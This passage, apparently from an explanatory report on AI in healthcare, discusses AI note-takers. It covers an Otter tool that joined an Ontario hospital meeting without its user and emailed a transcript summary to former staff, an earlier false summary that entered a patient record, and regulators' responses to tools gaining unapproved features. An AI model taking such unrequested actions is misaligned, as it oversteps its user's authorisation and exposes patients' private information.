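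A single case like this shows that a false summary can pass through a human check, enter a record and lead to an unnecessary appointment, but it cannot show how often that happens. To estimate a rate, someone would need to know how many summaries Annie had produced and check a random sample against the original documents. One patient's experience also cannot show whether such errors are more common in some groups than in others.

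### Note-takers that act without a request

Software can also cause harm when the text it produces is accurate. In September 2024, an AI note-taker made by Otter joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital where doctors were discussing liver patients. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner traced it to a physician who had left the hospital the year before but was still on the invitation list. The physician had since installed the note-taker, which found the meeting in his calendar and joined without him. It recorded the discussion and emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to everyone on the list, including people who no longer worked at the hospital.

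This incident began with an outdated calendar invitation, not a hallucination. The harmful step was a state-changing action, an unrequested email, and checking the summary's accuracy would not have prevented it. A hospital could have stopped it earlier by removing former staff from invitations, admitting only known participants to the meeting or blocking unapproved recording tools.

In June 2025, NHS England warned that clinicians were widely using AI note-takers that did not meet its standards. Its guidance treats software that generates summaries as a medical device, subject to the medicines regulator's rules. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, sets a different threshold. A tool that only transcribes a consultation is not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is. The regulator found that some note-takers had gained such features without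 the necessary approval.

That finding is a real example of the scope creep that Mello feared in Utah. A clinic may approve a product to take notes and find after a software update that it also recommends treatments.

Any such change can now reach many patients quickly. At a Canadian meeting described by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), participants broadly agreed that AI note-takers had spread faster than most expected, while public trust had not kept pace.
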